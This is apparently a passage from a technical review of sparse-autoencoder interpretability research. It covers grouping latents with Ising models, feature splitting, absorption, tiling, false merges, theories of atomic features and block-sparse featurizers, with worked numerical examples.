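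A calibrated search could also use the best plane's score instead of the average score. The best of ten planes will score higher by chance than a single plane, but this also happens in the shuffled clouds, so the comparison remains fair.

The computation would be manageable. With 100 shuffles per cluster and four planes, we would have 400,000 clouds to score. Gradient descent took a minute on each synthetic cloud, and at that rate the scoring would take about 280 days on one machine. But the work is easy to divide among many machines, and a direct search over angles should be faster.

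Shuffling tests only whether the latents are related at all, and a cluster could pass because of a parent–child relationship or a shared intensity. A better test of whether the days of the week are one feature is to simulate data from seven separate features with the observed frequencies and similarities, then pass the data through the same steps. If the simulated clusters scored as highly as the real one, the score would not be evidence for a single feature.

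### Grouping latents by when they fire

Changing the scoring can't help if the latents never end up in the same cluster. Engels and colleagues suggested also using information about when latents fire, for instance by linking two latents by the higher of their cosine similarity and the Jaccard similarity of the inputs on which they fire.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) goes further and ignores directions when forming groups. The researchers argue that directions are unreliable because a few latents that jointly span a shape can be nearly perpendicular, while latents that cover different parts of it need not point in similar directions. They record only whether each latent is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

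exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i tends to fire. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given the state of all the other latents.

With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [p(both) p(neither) / (p(only i) p(only j))]

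The following values are for two latents that each fire on 10% of inputs.

| Relationship | Inputs on which both fire | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0 |
| Often together | 5% | 0.71 |
| Almost never together | 0.01% | −1.21 |

The independent pair fires at the same rates as the two on-off features that shared 0.75 bits once the inactive inputs were excluded. Its coupling is zero because the formula also counts inputs on which neither latent fires.

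With more latents, the model can separate direct from indirect relationships. Suppose latents for "potato" and "oven" are each coupled to a latent for "cooking" with J = 1 but have zero coupling to each other, and all three fire half the time. The correlation between "potato" and "oven" is then 0.58. If the SAE has no latent for the common cause, in this case cooking, the model will couple "potato" and "oven" directly.

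Computing the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible pattern, about 10¹⁵⁴ of them for 512 latents. The researchers instead choose the couplings that best predict each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that keeps weak couplings small. They then apply Louvain clustering, a standard method for finding densely connected groups in a network, to the absolute values of the couplings, so strong exclusion links two latents just as strong co-firing does. Both kinds of link are needed because an SAE can represent a shape with latents that fire together (capture), latents that take turns firing (shattering), or a redundant mixture of the two (dilution).

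### The evidence for the Ising method

The researchers first tested the method on 48 synthetic shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, placed in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents each, varying the limit on how many could fire at once from 3 to 25. When the limit was about 8 to 16, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true shapes. The blocks were weak at lower limits and fragmented at higher ones. Rebuilding the points from the recovered groups reproduced all eight types of shape. The researchers show this in plots and don't report what share of the latents ended up in the right group.

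The benchmark is easier than a language model in two ways. First, the 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions if a line segment counts as one, slightly fewer than are available. The random subspaces still overlap, but there is far less crowding than researchers expect in a language model. Second, the shapes appear independently of one another, except that each data point contains a fixed number of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can distinguish parts of one shape from separate concepts that often occur together. Making that distinction is the main reason for using an Ising model.

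The researchers used an SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 latents, of which 64 fire on an average input. The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups, which are three of the nine shapes the researchers had studied using labelled prompts. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is encouraging, but a few successful examples don't show how many of the groups are meaningful.

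They also compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that another does) separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them. This is direct evidence that direction similarity can miss latents that belong together, but it is weaker evidence against the 2024 search than it appears. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers choose a shape's latents one at a time, removing what each explains before choosing the next. If they chose these nine in the same way, they favoured latents with dissimilar directions. The 2024 search also doesn't need every pair of latents in a cluster to be similar, because it can connect two dissimilar latents through others.

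Conditional co-activation works well enough that the Ising model may not be worth its extra complexity. The Ising model's advantage should be greatest for latents that exclude each other, but exclusion is hard to detect when latents rarely fire. In the Llama SAE, an average latent fires on 1 in 512 tokens, so two independent latents would fire together about once in 262,000 tokens. In a sample of one million tokens, around 2% of such pairs would, by chance, never fire together. With 537 million pairs in the SAE, roughly 12 million would look mutually exclusive when they are not.

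The researchers describe this kind of analysis as unreliable and "a workaround, not a solution". They say the grouping works worst under dilution, and they place the SAEs they trained on Llama in that category. They also check whether the activity in each group is concentrated in a few principal components. Passing this check shows that a group is low-dimensional but not that it is irreducible. Latents for latitude and longitude would fire together on place names and pass easily, so groups found this way still need the separability and mixture tests.

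## False splits and false merges

Every method for finding clusters starts from an SAE's latents, which may not match the model's features one to one. Several latents may correspond to one feature (a false split), or one latent or cluster may combine several features (a false merge).

### Splitting, absorption and tiling

A large SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, Bricken and colleagues found three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

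Such a split may be real, since the model may treat the three kinds of base64 differently. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an SAE for Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case L and the other on those that start with a capital L. To detect such splits, they train a simple classifier on the best latent and then on the best two. If the second latent makes the classifier much more accurate, each latent probably covers part of the broader concept.

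In absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. This happens when a child concept never occurs without its parent, as with the word "short" and starting with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption using an SAE with four latents and four features in perpendicular directions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions.

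The sparsity penalty explains why the parent's latent stays off when the parent and child occur together. If both have strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a single latent along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a strength of 1.41. The parent's latent stays off if its encoder vector is the parent's direction minus the child's, because the two contributions then cancel.

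In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detects words starting with S fairly well but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction has a small component (a cosine similarity of 0.12) along the direction that a linear probe uses for "starts with S". Switching off this latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the small component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent it.

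Tiling affects features with a continuous range of values, such as the circle covered by more and more latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a less tidy example from Llama-3.1-8B, where calendar years form a helix. Most of the SAEs had some latents that fire every ten years, on years with the same last digit, and others for the decade.

| | What the model represents | What the latents do | Example |
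|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A broad concept with narrower kinds | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | Base64 letters, digits and encoded text |
| Absorption | A parent that is always active with its child | The parent's latent is off on some of the child's inputs, and the child's latent includes the parent's direction | "Starts with S" and "short" |
| Tiling | One feature with a continuous range of values | Each latent fires on part of the range | Years |

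### Capture, shattering and dilution

The alternative to tiling is capture, in which a small, fixed set of latents represents the whole feature. Suppose the feature's values form a shape, or manifold, that lies in a subspace of k dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines capture at precision ε as follows: there is a set S of at most k latents such that, for every point x on the shape,

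‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs only over the latents in S. (The definition leaves out the SAE's constant vector.)

The paper proves that an idealised decoder captures the shape if three conditions hold: some k latents span the subspace exactly, every pair of directions in the SAE has a dot product below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the SAE reconstructs the shape with an error of at most λ. The precision of the capture is proportional to λ. The limit on dot products is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a feature that needs three dimensions.

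These conditions are restrictive. The limit on dot products applies to the whole SAE, so it excludes a finely tiled ring from the start. The idealised decoder also replaces the SAE's own encoder with a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time and can give them negative strengths. With ReLU, a circle around zero needs at least three latents, because two can only reach the points between their directions. (Two are enough if the SAE's constant vector moves the circle, but then both must also fire whenever the feature is absent.)

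An SAE that uses more latents than the shape has dimensions can fail to capture the shape in two ways. In shattering, the latents take turns firing. In dilution, several redundant latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the shape. The paper distinguishes capture, shattering and dilution by the size of the group of latents and the average sign of its Ising couplings, which is close to +1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering and in between for dilution. Suppose 12 latents lie around a circle, each coupled positively with its two neighbours and negatively with all the others. Of the 66 pairs, 12 are positive, so the average is −0.64, fairly close to shattering. If each latent is instead coupled positively with the three nearest latents on either side, the average is 0.09, which indicates dilution.

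The researchers looked for these regimes in the synthetic benchmark they used for the Ising method. Each input in the benchmark combines four shapes. For each shape, they picked the few latents whose directions explained most of its variance and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed it. The score was highest when the limit was about four active latents per input. With a lower limit, unrelated shapes shared latents. The paper also calls this shattering, although it doesn't match the paper's formal definition of the term. With a higher limit, many redundant latents fired at each point.

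A limit of four latents allows only one per shape on average, whereas capturing four average shapes would take 10 or 11. The peak is therefore the best score among these SAEs and does not mean that they met the formal condition. For Llama-3.1-8B, reconstruction averaged over several shapes and five SAE designs kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions, so the researchers conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute such features.

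### Latents that never fire together

Because of shattering, a feature is not necessarily reducible just because its latents never fire together. If a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent never fire on the same input, they could represent two mutually exclusive features or cover different parts of one feature, and the firing patterns would be the same either way.

Latents can also be mutually exclusive when the underlying features are independent. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes, and a large SAE has one latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square". If colour and shape are independent, the point cloud rebuilt from all nine latents splits into a colour part and a shape part, and the separability test would find this split. The firing pattern alone would suggest nine exclusive features, because only one latent fires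 at a time.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M that rarely fire together but have almost the same effect on the model. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their encoder vectors differ (a cosine similarity of 0.21), while their decoder directions are similar (0.74). When the researchers added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent fires, both raised the model's score for the same target word by a similar amount, and the overall changes in output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. About a fifth of the latent pairs with similar decoder directions in their SAEs mostly fire at different positions, but they tested the effects of only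 this one pair.

Several kinds of evidence can help to tell tiles from exclusive features.

| Evidence | Tiles of one continuous feature | Exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations that lie between the latents' directions | Common | Rare |
| A latent's strength as the concept's value changes | Rises and falls gradually, often overlapping with its neighbours | Changes abruptly |
| Reconstruction error within the cluster's subspace | Largest at the borders between latents | No such pattern |
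| Other SAEs trained on the same activations | The borders move | Similar latents reappear |

The reconstruction error is easy to check and can be large. If four latents cover a circle and only the strongest one fires, the SAE loses half of the squared length at the border between two latents and 18% on average. With 12 latents, the average loss is about 2%, so this check works best when few latents cover the circle. If the features were truly exclusive and lay exactly along the latents' directions, the error would be zero apart from noise and the effect of the penalty.

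The other checks also have some support from real models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that the strengths of the year latents change smoothly from one year to the next. It also compared SAEs of different designs. Their individual directions matched poorly, but the coordinates that their latents jointly give to points on a shape matched closely. One would expect this if each SAE placed its borders differently on the same shape.

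All four checks depend on the feature being continuous. A feature with only seven values, such as the day of the week, has gaps between them and sharp changes in strength, and every SAE may well find the same seven latents, even if the later layers use the values as one ordered set. The checks would therefore favour exclusive features whether or not that is correct, and only tests of how the model uses the days could settle the question.

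### Why single directions lead to splitting

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that features with two or more dimensions promote splitting through two mechanisms. The paper assumes the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis with added noise, but its main theorems consider one feature at a time, without noise and at a fixed strength t, so the feature's values lie on a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere of radius t.

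One mechanism is geometric. Suppose the feature has d dimensions, its values fill at least a patch of the sphere without gaps, and at most k latents may fire for it. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions needed to rebuild every value with an error of at most ε is at least

C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch, and ε must be less than t times the sine of the patch's angular radius. Counting explains the exponent: N directions form at most about Nᵏ groups of k, and each group covers only a thin band of the sphere. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough to rebuild every value exactly.

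For a circle with one active latent, halving the allowed error doubles this bound on the number of latents. For a three-dimensional feature, halving the error quadruples the bound if only one latent can be active at a time, but raises it by only 41% if two can be active. Reconstructing every point of a circle to within a tenth of its radius takes 16 lines through the centre. This requires 32 latents, because a ReLU latent covers only half of its line.

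Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to several features by adding μst and the noise level to ε, where s is the number of active features and μ is the largest overlap between their subspaces. This requires μ(2s − 1) to be less than 1. With 64 active features, μ must be below 0.008, but two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.016. The theorem is therefore more informative about isolated features than about activations in which many features are active.

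The other mechanism comes from the penalty on activation strengths, and it applies even if enough latents can fire. Dalili and Mahdavi start with an SAE that contains d perpendicular directions spanning the feature exactly, as well as a spare latent. The feature's values are spread evenly over the sphere, and each input gets the strengths that minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

For an input that uses all d directions, the penalty shrinks each strength by λ, which leaves an error of λ along every axis. A latent pointing diagonally between the axes leaves a smaller error and needs less total strength. On a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, a point halfway between the two axes has a loss of 0.131 with the original directions and 0.095 with a diagonal latent.

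They prove that, if λ/t is small enough, turning the spare latent towards the diagonal leaves the average loss unchanged at first and then lowers it by at least

λ²(g − 1)²/2^(d + 1)

where g rises from 1 to √d as the latent turns. The true directions plus an idle spare latent are therefore never the best solution. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that further latents keep lowering the loss until every direction on the sphere is within an angle of about λ/t of some latent. This takes a number of latents proportional to (t/λ)^(d − 1), which grows exponentially with the feature's dimension.

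The result does not fully support their conclusion that the objective drives SAEs to split features. The loss is flat at first, so gradient descent has no slope to follow from that starting point. The proof therefore shows that a better solution exists, but not that training reaches it. The proof also covers only the penalty on strengths. Some of the designs that diluted features in Llama-3.1-8B have no such penalty and instead limit how many latents can fire, so something else must contribute to the dilution in those designs.

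Both mechanisms also assume that the values vary continuously. If the days of the week are seven single points at a fixed strength, seven latents give each day its own direction, and more latents would not help.

### When extra latents go to one feature

In Dalili and Mahdavi's argument, the spare latent has no other use. In a real SAE, it could represent a new feature instead. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this trade-off. It assumes that each latent fires for only one feature, that its direction lies within that feature's subspace, and that all the subspaces are perpendicular. The researchers acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions. Under them, the SAE's average loss is

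p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss when it is active. The numbers of latents must add up to the SAE's total, N.

An additional latent is best used where it lowers this sum the most. Suppose a ring is active on 1% of inputs, and one more tile would lower its loss by 0.002. The average loss would fall by 0.00002. A new latent for a feature that is active on one input in 100,000 might lower that feature's loss by 0.9, but the average would fall by only 0.000009. The extra tile lowers the average loss more than twice as much, even though it adds no new feature.

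This problem doesn't arise if every feature is either on or off, because one latent per feature is enough and an SAE with N latents finds the N most frequent features. To study continuous features, the researchers assume that the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α) and that n latents reduce the loss on that feature to n^−β. If α is large, frequencies fall quickly, and if β is small, extra latents keep lowering the loss for a long time.

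| | α smaller than β | β smaller than α |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss is proportional to | N^−α | N^−β |
| Number of features found is proportional to | N | N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)) |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only 5.4 times as many features. The effect can be much larger if a single common feature is continuous. In one simulation where all the other features were on or off and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The remaining 97 million or so latents all represented the continuous feature.

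The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because they don't know α or β for a language model. Their experiments with synthetic shapes give some reason to doubt it. SAEs trained on a single circle or sphere of fixed radius could keep lowering their loss by tiling. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving early and the SAEs didn't tile the shape. The cone of days in GPT-2 also varies in intensity, so it may be closer to the varying-radius case, which Dalili and Mahdavi's fixed-strength theorems don't cover. The tiling in Llama-3.1-8B shows that real features split, but not that they take up most of an SAE.

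### False merges

A false merge can occur inside a single latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, its latents mix the directions of correlated features. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. The mixing gets worse as the SAE gets smaller.

Suppose an SAE has one latent available for two features in perpendicular directions. Feature A has strength 1 whenever it is active. Feature B is active on half of those inputs, also at strength 1, and never occurs without A. A latent that points exactly along A leaves an average squared error of 0.5. The best direction is tilted 32 degrees towards B and reduces the error to 0.19. This latent detects A correctly, but its direction always includes some of B.

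Large SAEs can also merge features. The "blue square" latent reduces total activation strength, as absorption does. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues added latents from larger GPT-2 SAEs to smaller ones. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried new information. Latents with a closer match tended to worsen it, because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Some of the latents with a closer match resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they were combinations.

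Leask and colleagues then trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. A meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers take this as evidence that latents in large SAEs are often not basic units.

The direction's closeness to such a sum is informative, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a separate feature for Einstein. The three named parts would fit Max Planck equally well, so the model needs some other way to tell the two apart. Meta-SAEs can also produce parts with no meaning of their own. For example, if the directions for the seven days of the week form a flat ring, a meta-SAE could rebuild all seven from three directions 120 degrees apart.

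Zhang and Wang looked for hidden merges in more than 600 SAEs by testing whether a language model could use a short description of a latent to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the dominant latents (the quarter that account for most of the total activation) and 64.1% of the time for the rest, where random guessing would give 17%. The difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. A low score could also mean that a latent has one meaning that is hard to describe. But in synthetic data with known concepts, the dominant latents were also less likely to fire on only one concept, which makes merging a more plausible explanation.

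The dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, where a near-duplicate is a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Some of these may be tiles rather than duplicates, since eight latents evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of 0.71 with their neighbours, just above the threshold.

Researchers can also create false merges when they group latents. Clustering by direction may link unrelated features through a chain of similar latents, or because their directions are close together due to superposition. Clustering by co-firing may link concepts that often occur in the same texts. The separability test can undo such a merge if the concepts are independent, but correlated concepts, such as temperature and day length, can still pass as one irreducible feature.

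### The cost of each error

False splits inflate a count of features, making a model appear to represent more than it does. Counting the latents of the simulation's 100-million-latent SAE would overstate the number of features it had found by a factor of more than 30. False merges inside latents have the opposite effect, but this can be hidden when the latents represent combinations. For example, nine colour–shape latents look like more features than the three colours and three shapes they combine. False splits are usually easier to repair than false merges, because a good grouping of latents can recover a split feature, but no grouping can separate two features inside one latent.

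A tile's label, such as "Monday", can be accurate but too narrow. Absorption is more dangerous because the label seems to describe the whole concept. Someone using a "deception" latent to monitor a model could miss the cases that a narrower latent had absorbed.

A label for a merged latent may describe only one of its concepts, and routine checks can miss this. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, the label "Socrates" would appear perfectly accurate, as would a label for anything else absent from it.

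Steering with one tile of a feature can push the activation vector off the shape that the model uses. Suppose a vector lies at Monday on a ring of radius 1. Adding the Tuesday latent at strength 1 moves it only halfway to Tuesday and makes it 80% longer. With absorption, switching off the "starts with S" latent has no effect on "short", because the latent is already off for that word. Steering with the merged latent, which is tilted 32 degrees from feature A, adds 0.85 of A and 0.53 of feature B per unit, even when only A is wanted.

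In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main steering demonstrations with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Some of these similar latents could be false splits of one feature, or they could be separate features with related meanings. Mistaking one for the other would mean steering with too few latents or too many.

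## Whether the basic units are directions or subspaces

When an SAE splits a feature, the SAE may be too small or too sparse, or single directions may be the wrong units to look for. Peng and colleagues (2026) favor the first explanation. They propose that representations consist of one-dimensional "atomic" features, which SAEs recover if they have enough latents and let enough of them fire. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Structuring Sparsity* and replace the SAE's directions with small subspaces. Both proposals concern the whole dictionary, the full set of units from which a model builds its representations.

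### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Each representation is a sum of M unit-length directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The postulate also requires any weighted sum of up to 2K directions to have length at least γ‖v‖, where v is the list of weights and γ is a fixed positive number. This rules out redundant directions, so two different sets of strengths never produce the same vector, and the features can be read from the representation.

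The main theorem compares this dictionary with any other that reproduces every representation exactly and has the same kind of non-redundant directions. If the features combine richly enough, no other dictionary can use fewer than K active features per input, and the only one with the same M and K is the original. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features for some inputs. The researchers compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could save a word by naming the pair, but would then need two words ("tree-and-pavement" and "no pavement") for a tree alone.

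The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate. The theorem also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries with the same K, such as one with a few redundant tiles.

Its richness condition is hard to meet. For every group of K features, there must be inputs on which no other features are active, and the features' strengths on those inputs must not fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 2, the pairs of strengths can't all lie on a finite number of lines through zero. The largest SAEs in the study have 131,072 features and K = 128, which gives about 10⁴³⁹ such groups. The condition applies to all possible inputs, not just a sample, but many of these groups are unlikely to make a meaningful text.

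A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m with close to the lowest possible error recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant. As m grows, the tail T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries should keep the features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. This theorem has its own conditions: exactly K features are active on each input, no feature always accompanies another, and the strengths fill the whole range between 0 and 1. The guarantee is also weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary 256 times as large is guaranteed only about 16 times as many features, although SAEs recovered far more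 than the guaranteed number in simulations.

### Tests on two embedding models

To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The embeddings came from two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one match.

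In the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% of latents (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger SAEs. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The researchers also trained SAEs of size 16,384 on five different selections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across any two selections, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components.

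These results count against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but the matching rule is too loose to rule out tiling. Its cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 lets latents match when they are up to about 46 degrees apart. If an SAE has at least four evenly spaced latents on a ring, every direction in the ring's plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. A tile in a small SAE would therefore usually match one in a larger SAE, even if all the borders between tiles had moved.

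Matching latents by how their strengths correlate across texts is a better test. If a larger SAE cuts an on-off tile into halves, each half correlates with the original at about 0.71, while a quarter correlates at only 0.5. With the same threshold of 0.7, 59.7% and 66.4% of latents persisted by this measure. In simulations with only one-dimensional features, 94% to 96% persisted at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The lower persistence in the embedding models could mean that some features have several dimensions, but the researchers also knew the correct K only in the simulations.

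### Parent features that vanish and return

The theory also predicts that a parent feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough SAE. Suppose every text about cats or dogs is also about pets. With one latent for all three features, the best direction mixes them, and the latent fires on every text about pets. With two latents, one combines "pet" with "cat" and the other combines "pet" with "dog", so neither fires on every text about pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions "molecules".

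They found this pattern for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of test words on which the best latent for "starts with a" fires.

| Latents in the SAE | Words with "ah" | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, the latent that detects "ab" has a direction of roughly 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a". Across three sets of labelled hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), the average detection score at every level was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

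The number of latents may not be the main reason, though. The smallest SAEs could use only 32 latents per text and the largest could use 128. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit, the dip for "a" disappeared.

Molecules could also explain some clusters of similar directions, since latents that contain the same parent's direction point partly the same way. The median cosine similarity among 22 latents for "a" prefixes was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. A cluster found by direction similarity in a small SAE might therefore disappear in a larger one. This seems less likely for the days of the week, because a shared parent would make all pairs of days similar but not explain their order.

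### Whether a ring fits the theory

Peng and colleagues argue that rings and similar shapes are compatible with one-dimensional features. They embedded 366 dates, selected twelve month-related latents, and applied PCA to only the strengths of these latents. This ignores the latents' directions, but it still produced a curved shape like the one in the raw embeddings. They found a similar match for 374 colours using eight colour-related latents.

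Correlated strengths can be enough to produce a circle, just as slightly similar directions were for seven separate day latents. If twelve month features have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 for its own month and 0.3 for each of the two neighbouring months, PCA places the months on a perfect circle whose plane contains 40% of the variance.

But latents that each covered part of one continuous ring would overlap in the same way, so the experiment shows only that the shape is consistent with the theory. The researchers also chose the latents and filtered the colours by inspection. Twelve latents are enough for 366 dates, which slightly supports their view because an SAE with 131,072 latents could have divided a continuous year more finely. However, other latents may do so.

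A continuous ring meets only part of the richness condition. If the ring is flat and centred on zero, it conflicts with the postulate itself: two opposite points add up to zero, and so would a combination of at most 2K directions, which the postulate forbids. The ring needs an additional dimension, such as the intensity axis of the cone of days. Three directions spaced evenly around that axis can then produce every point on the ring, using strengths proportional to

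1 + cos(θ − φᵢ)

where θ is the position on the ring and φᵢ is the angle of direction i. As θ changes, the strengths trace a curve that doesn't fit into any finite number of planes through zero, so they vary enough. But the condition also requires inputs on which each direction is active without the other two, and the ring provides none. As a result, the three directions aren't unique. Turning all of them around the axis by any angle gives another dictionary with the same M and K. The recovery principle doesn't apply either, because the three directions are almost always active together and their strengths fill only a curve.

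Whether the theorem applies to seven separate day features depends on the type of representation, because it requires inputs on which several days are active at once. A whole-text embedding can meet this requirement, since a text can mention both Monday and Friday, but a single token normally names only one day.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Much as in the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, Fel and colleagues instead assume that a representation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, each inside its own subspace. Their featurizers (a general name for SAEs and similar methods) divide the learned directions into blocks of b. Each block has b coordinates, all zero when the block is inactive, and the rebuilt vector is the sum of the active blocks' contributions.

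They derive the training objective from a simple probabilistic model. Each block is active with a fixed probability, its coordinates are then spread evenly over a ball, and the input contains normally distributed noise. For known directions, the most probable coordinates are those that minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty adds λ once for each active block, no matter how many of the block's coordinates are nonzero, whereas an SAE penalizes each active latent separately. Whether a block is active depends only on the length of its coordinate vector, so the choice of axes inside the block doesn't matter, and the basic unit is the whole subspace.

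Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the researchers propose three approximations. The vanilla version computes all the coordinates with a linear encoder and keeps the k longest blocks. The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version sets blocks shorter than a learned threshold to zero and shortens the rest by that threshold. With a threshold of 2, for example, a block with coordinates (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to 3 and becomes (1.8, 2.4), while a block at (1, 1) becomes zero. None of the three versions uses ReLU, so coordinates can be negative and two directions are enough to represent a whole circle.

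### The comparison on synthetic shapes

The first test used data whose features were known. Fel and colleagues placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and half were discs or curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four features. Together the features need about 237 dimensions, so they are more crowded than in the similar benchmark for the Ising method. For each feature, the researchers chose the block that best predicted when the feature was active and measured how much of the feature's variance that block could explain.

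| Method | Average share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Least-squares fit using the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| SMixAE, with signed coordinates and block selection | 0.85 |
| MFA, as published | 0.38 |
| MFA, with subspaces added together | 0.88 |
| SAE | 0.53 |

SMixAE and MFA are other recent methods with multi-dimensional units. MFA does poorly because it treats each point as belonging to one region, with weights that express uncertainty about which one, so it can't represent two features that are present at once. Adding its subspaces together fixes much of this, which supports the researchers' claim that the principle matters more than the design.

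For the SAE, the score counted only as many latents as each feature has dimensions. If the SAE had used twelve latents to cover a circle, the score would have counted only two, even if all twelve together reconstructed the circle well. The low score shows that the SAE doesn't capture each shape with a small fixed group of latents, but it may still capture the shapes with more. The data also follow the model that motivates block sparsity. No feature needs more than three dimensions, and the best vanilla version used blocks of four and kept four blocks active, which matches the true number of features per point.

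### Dimensions in a vision model

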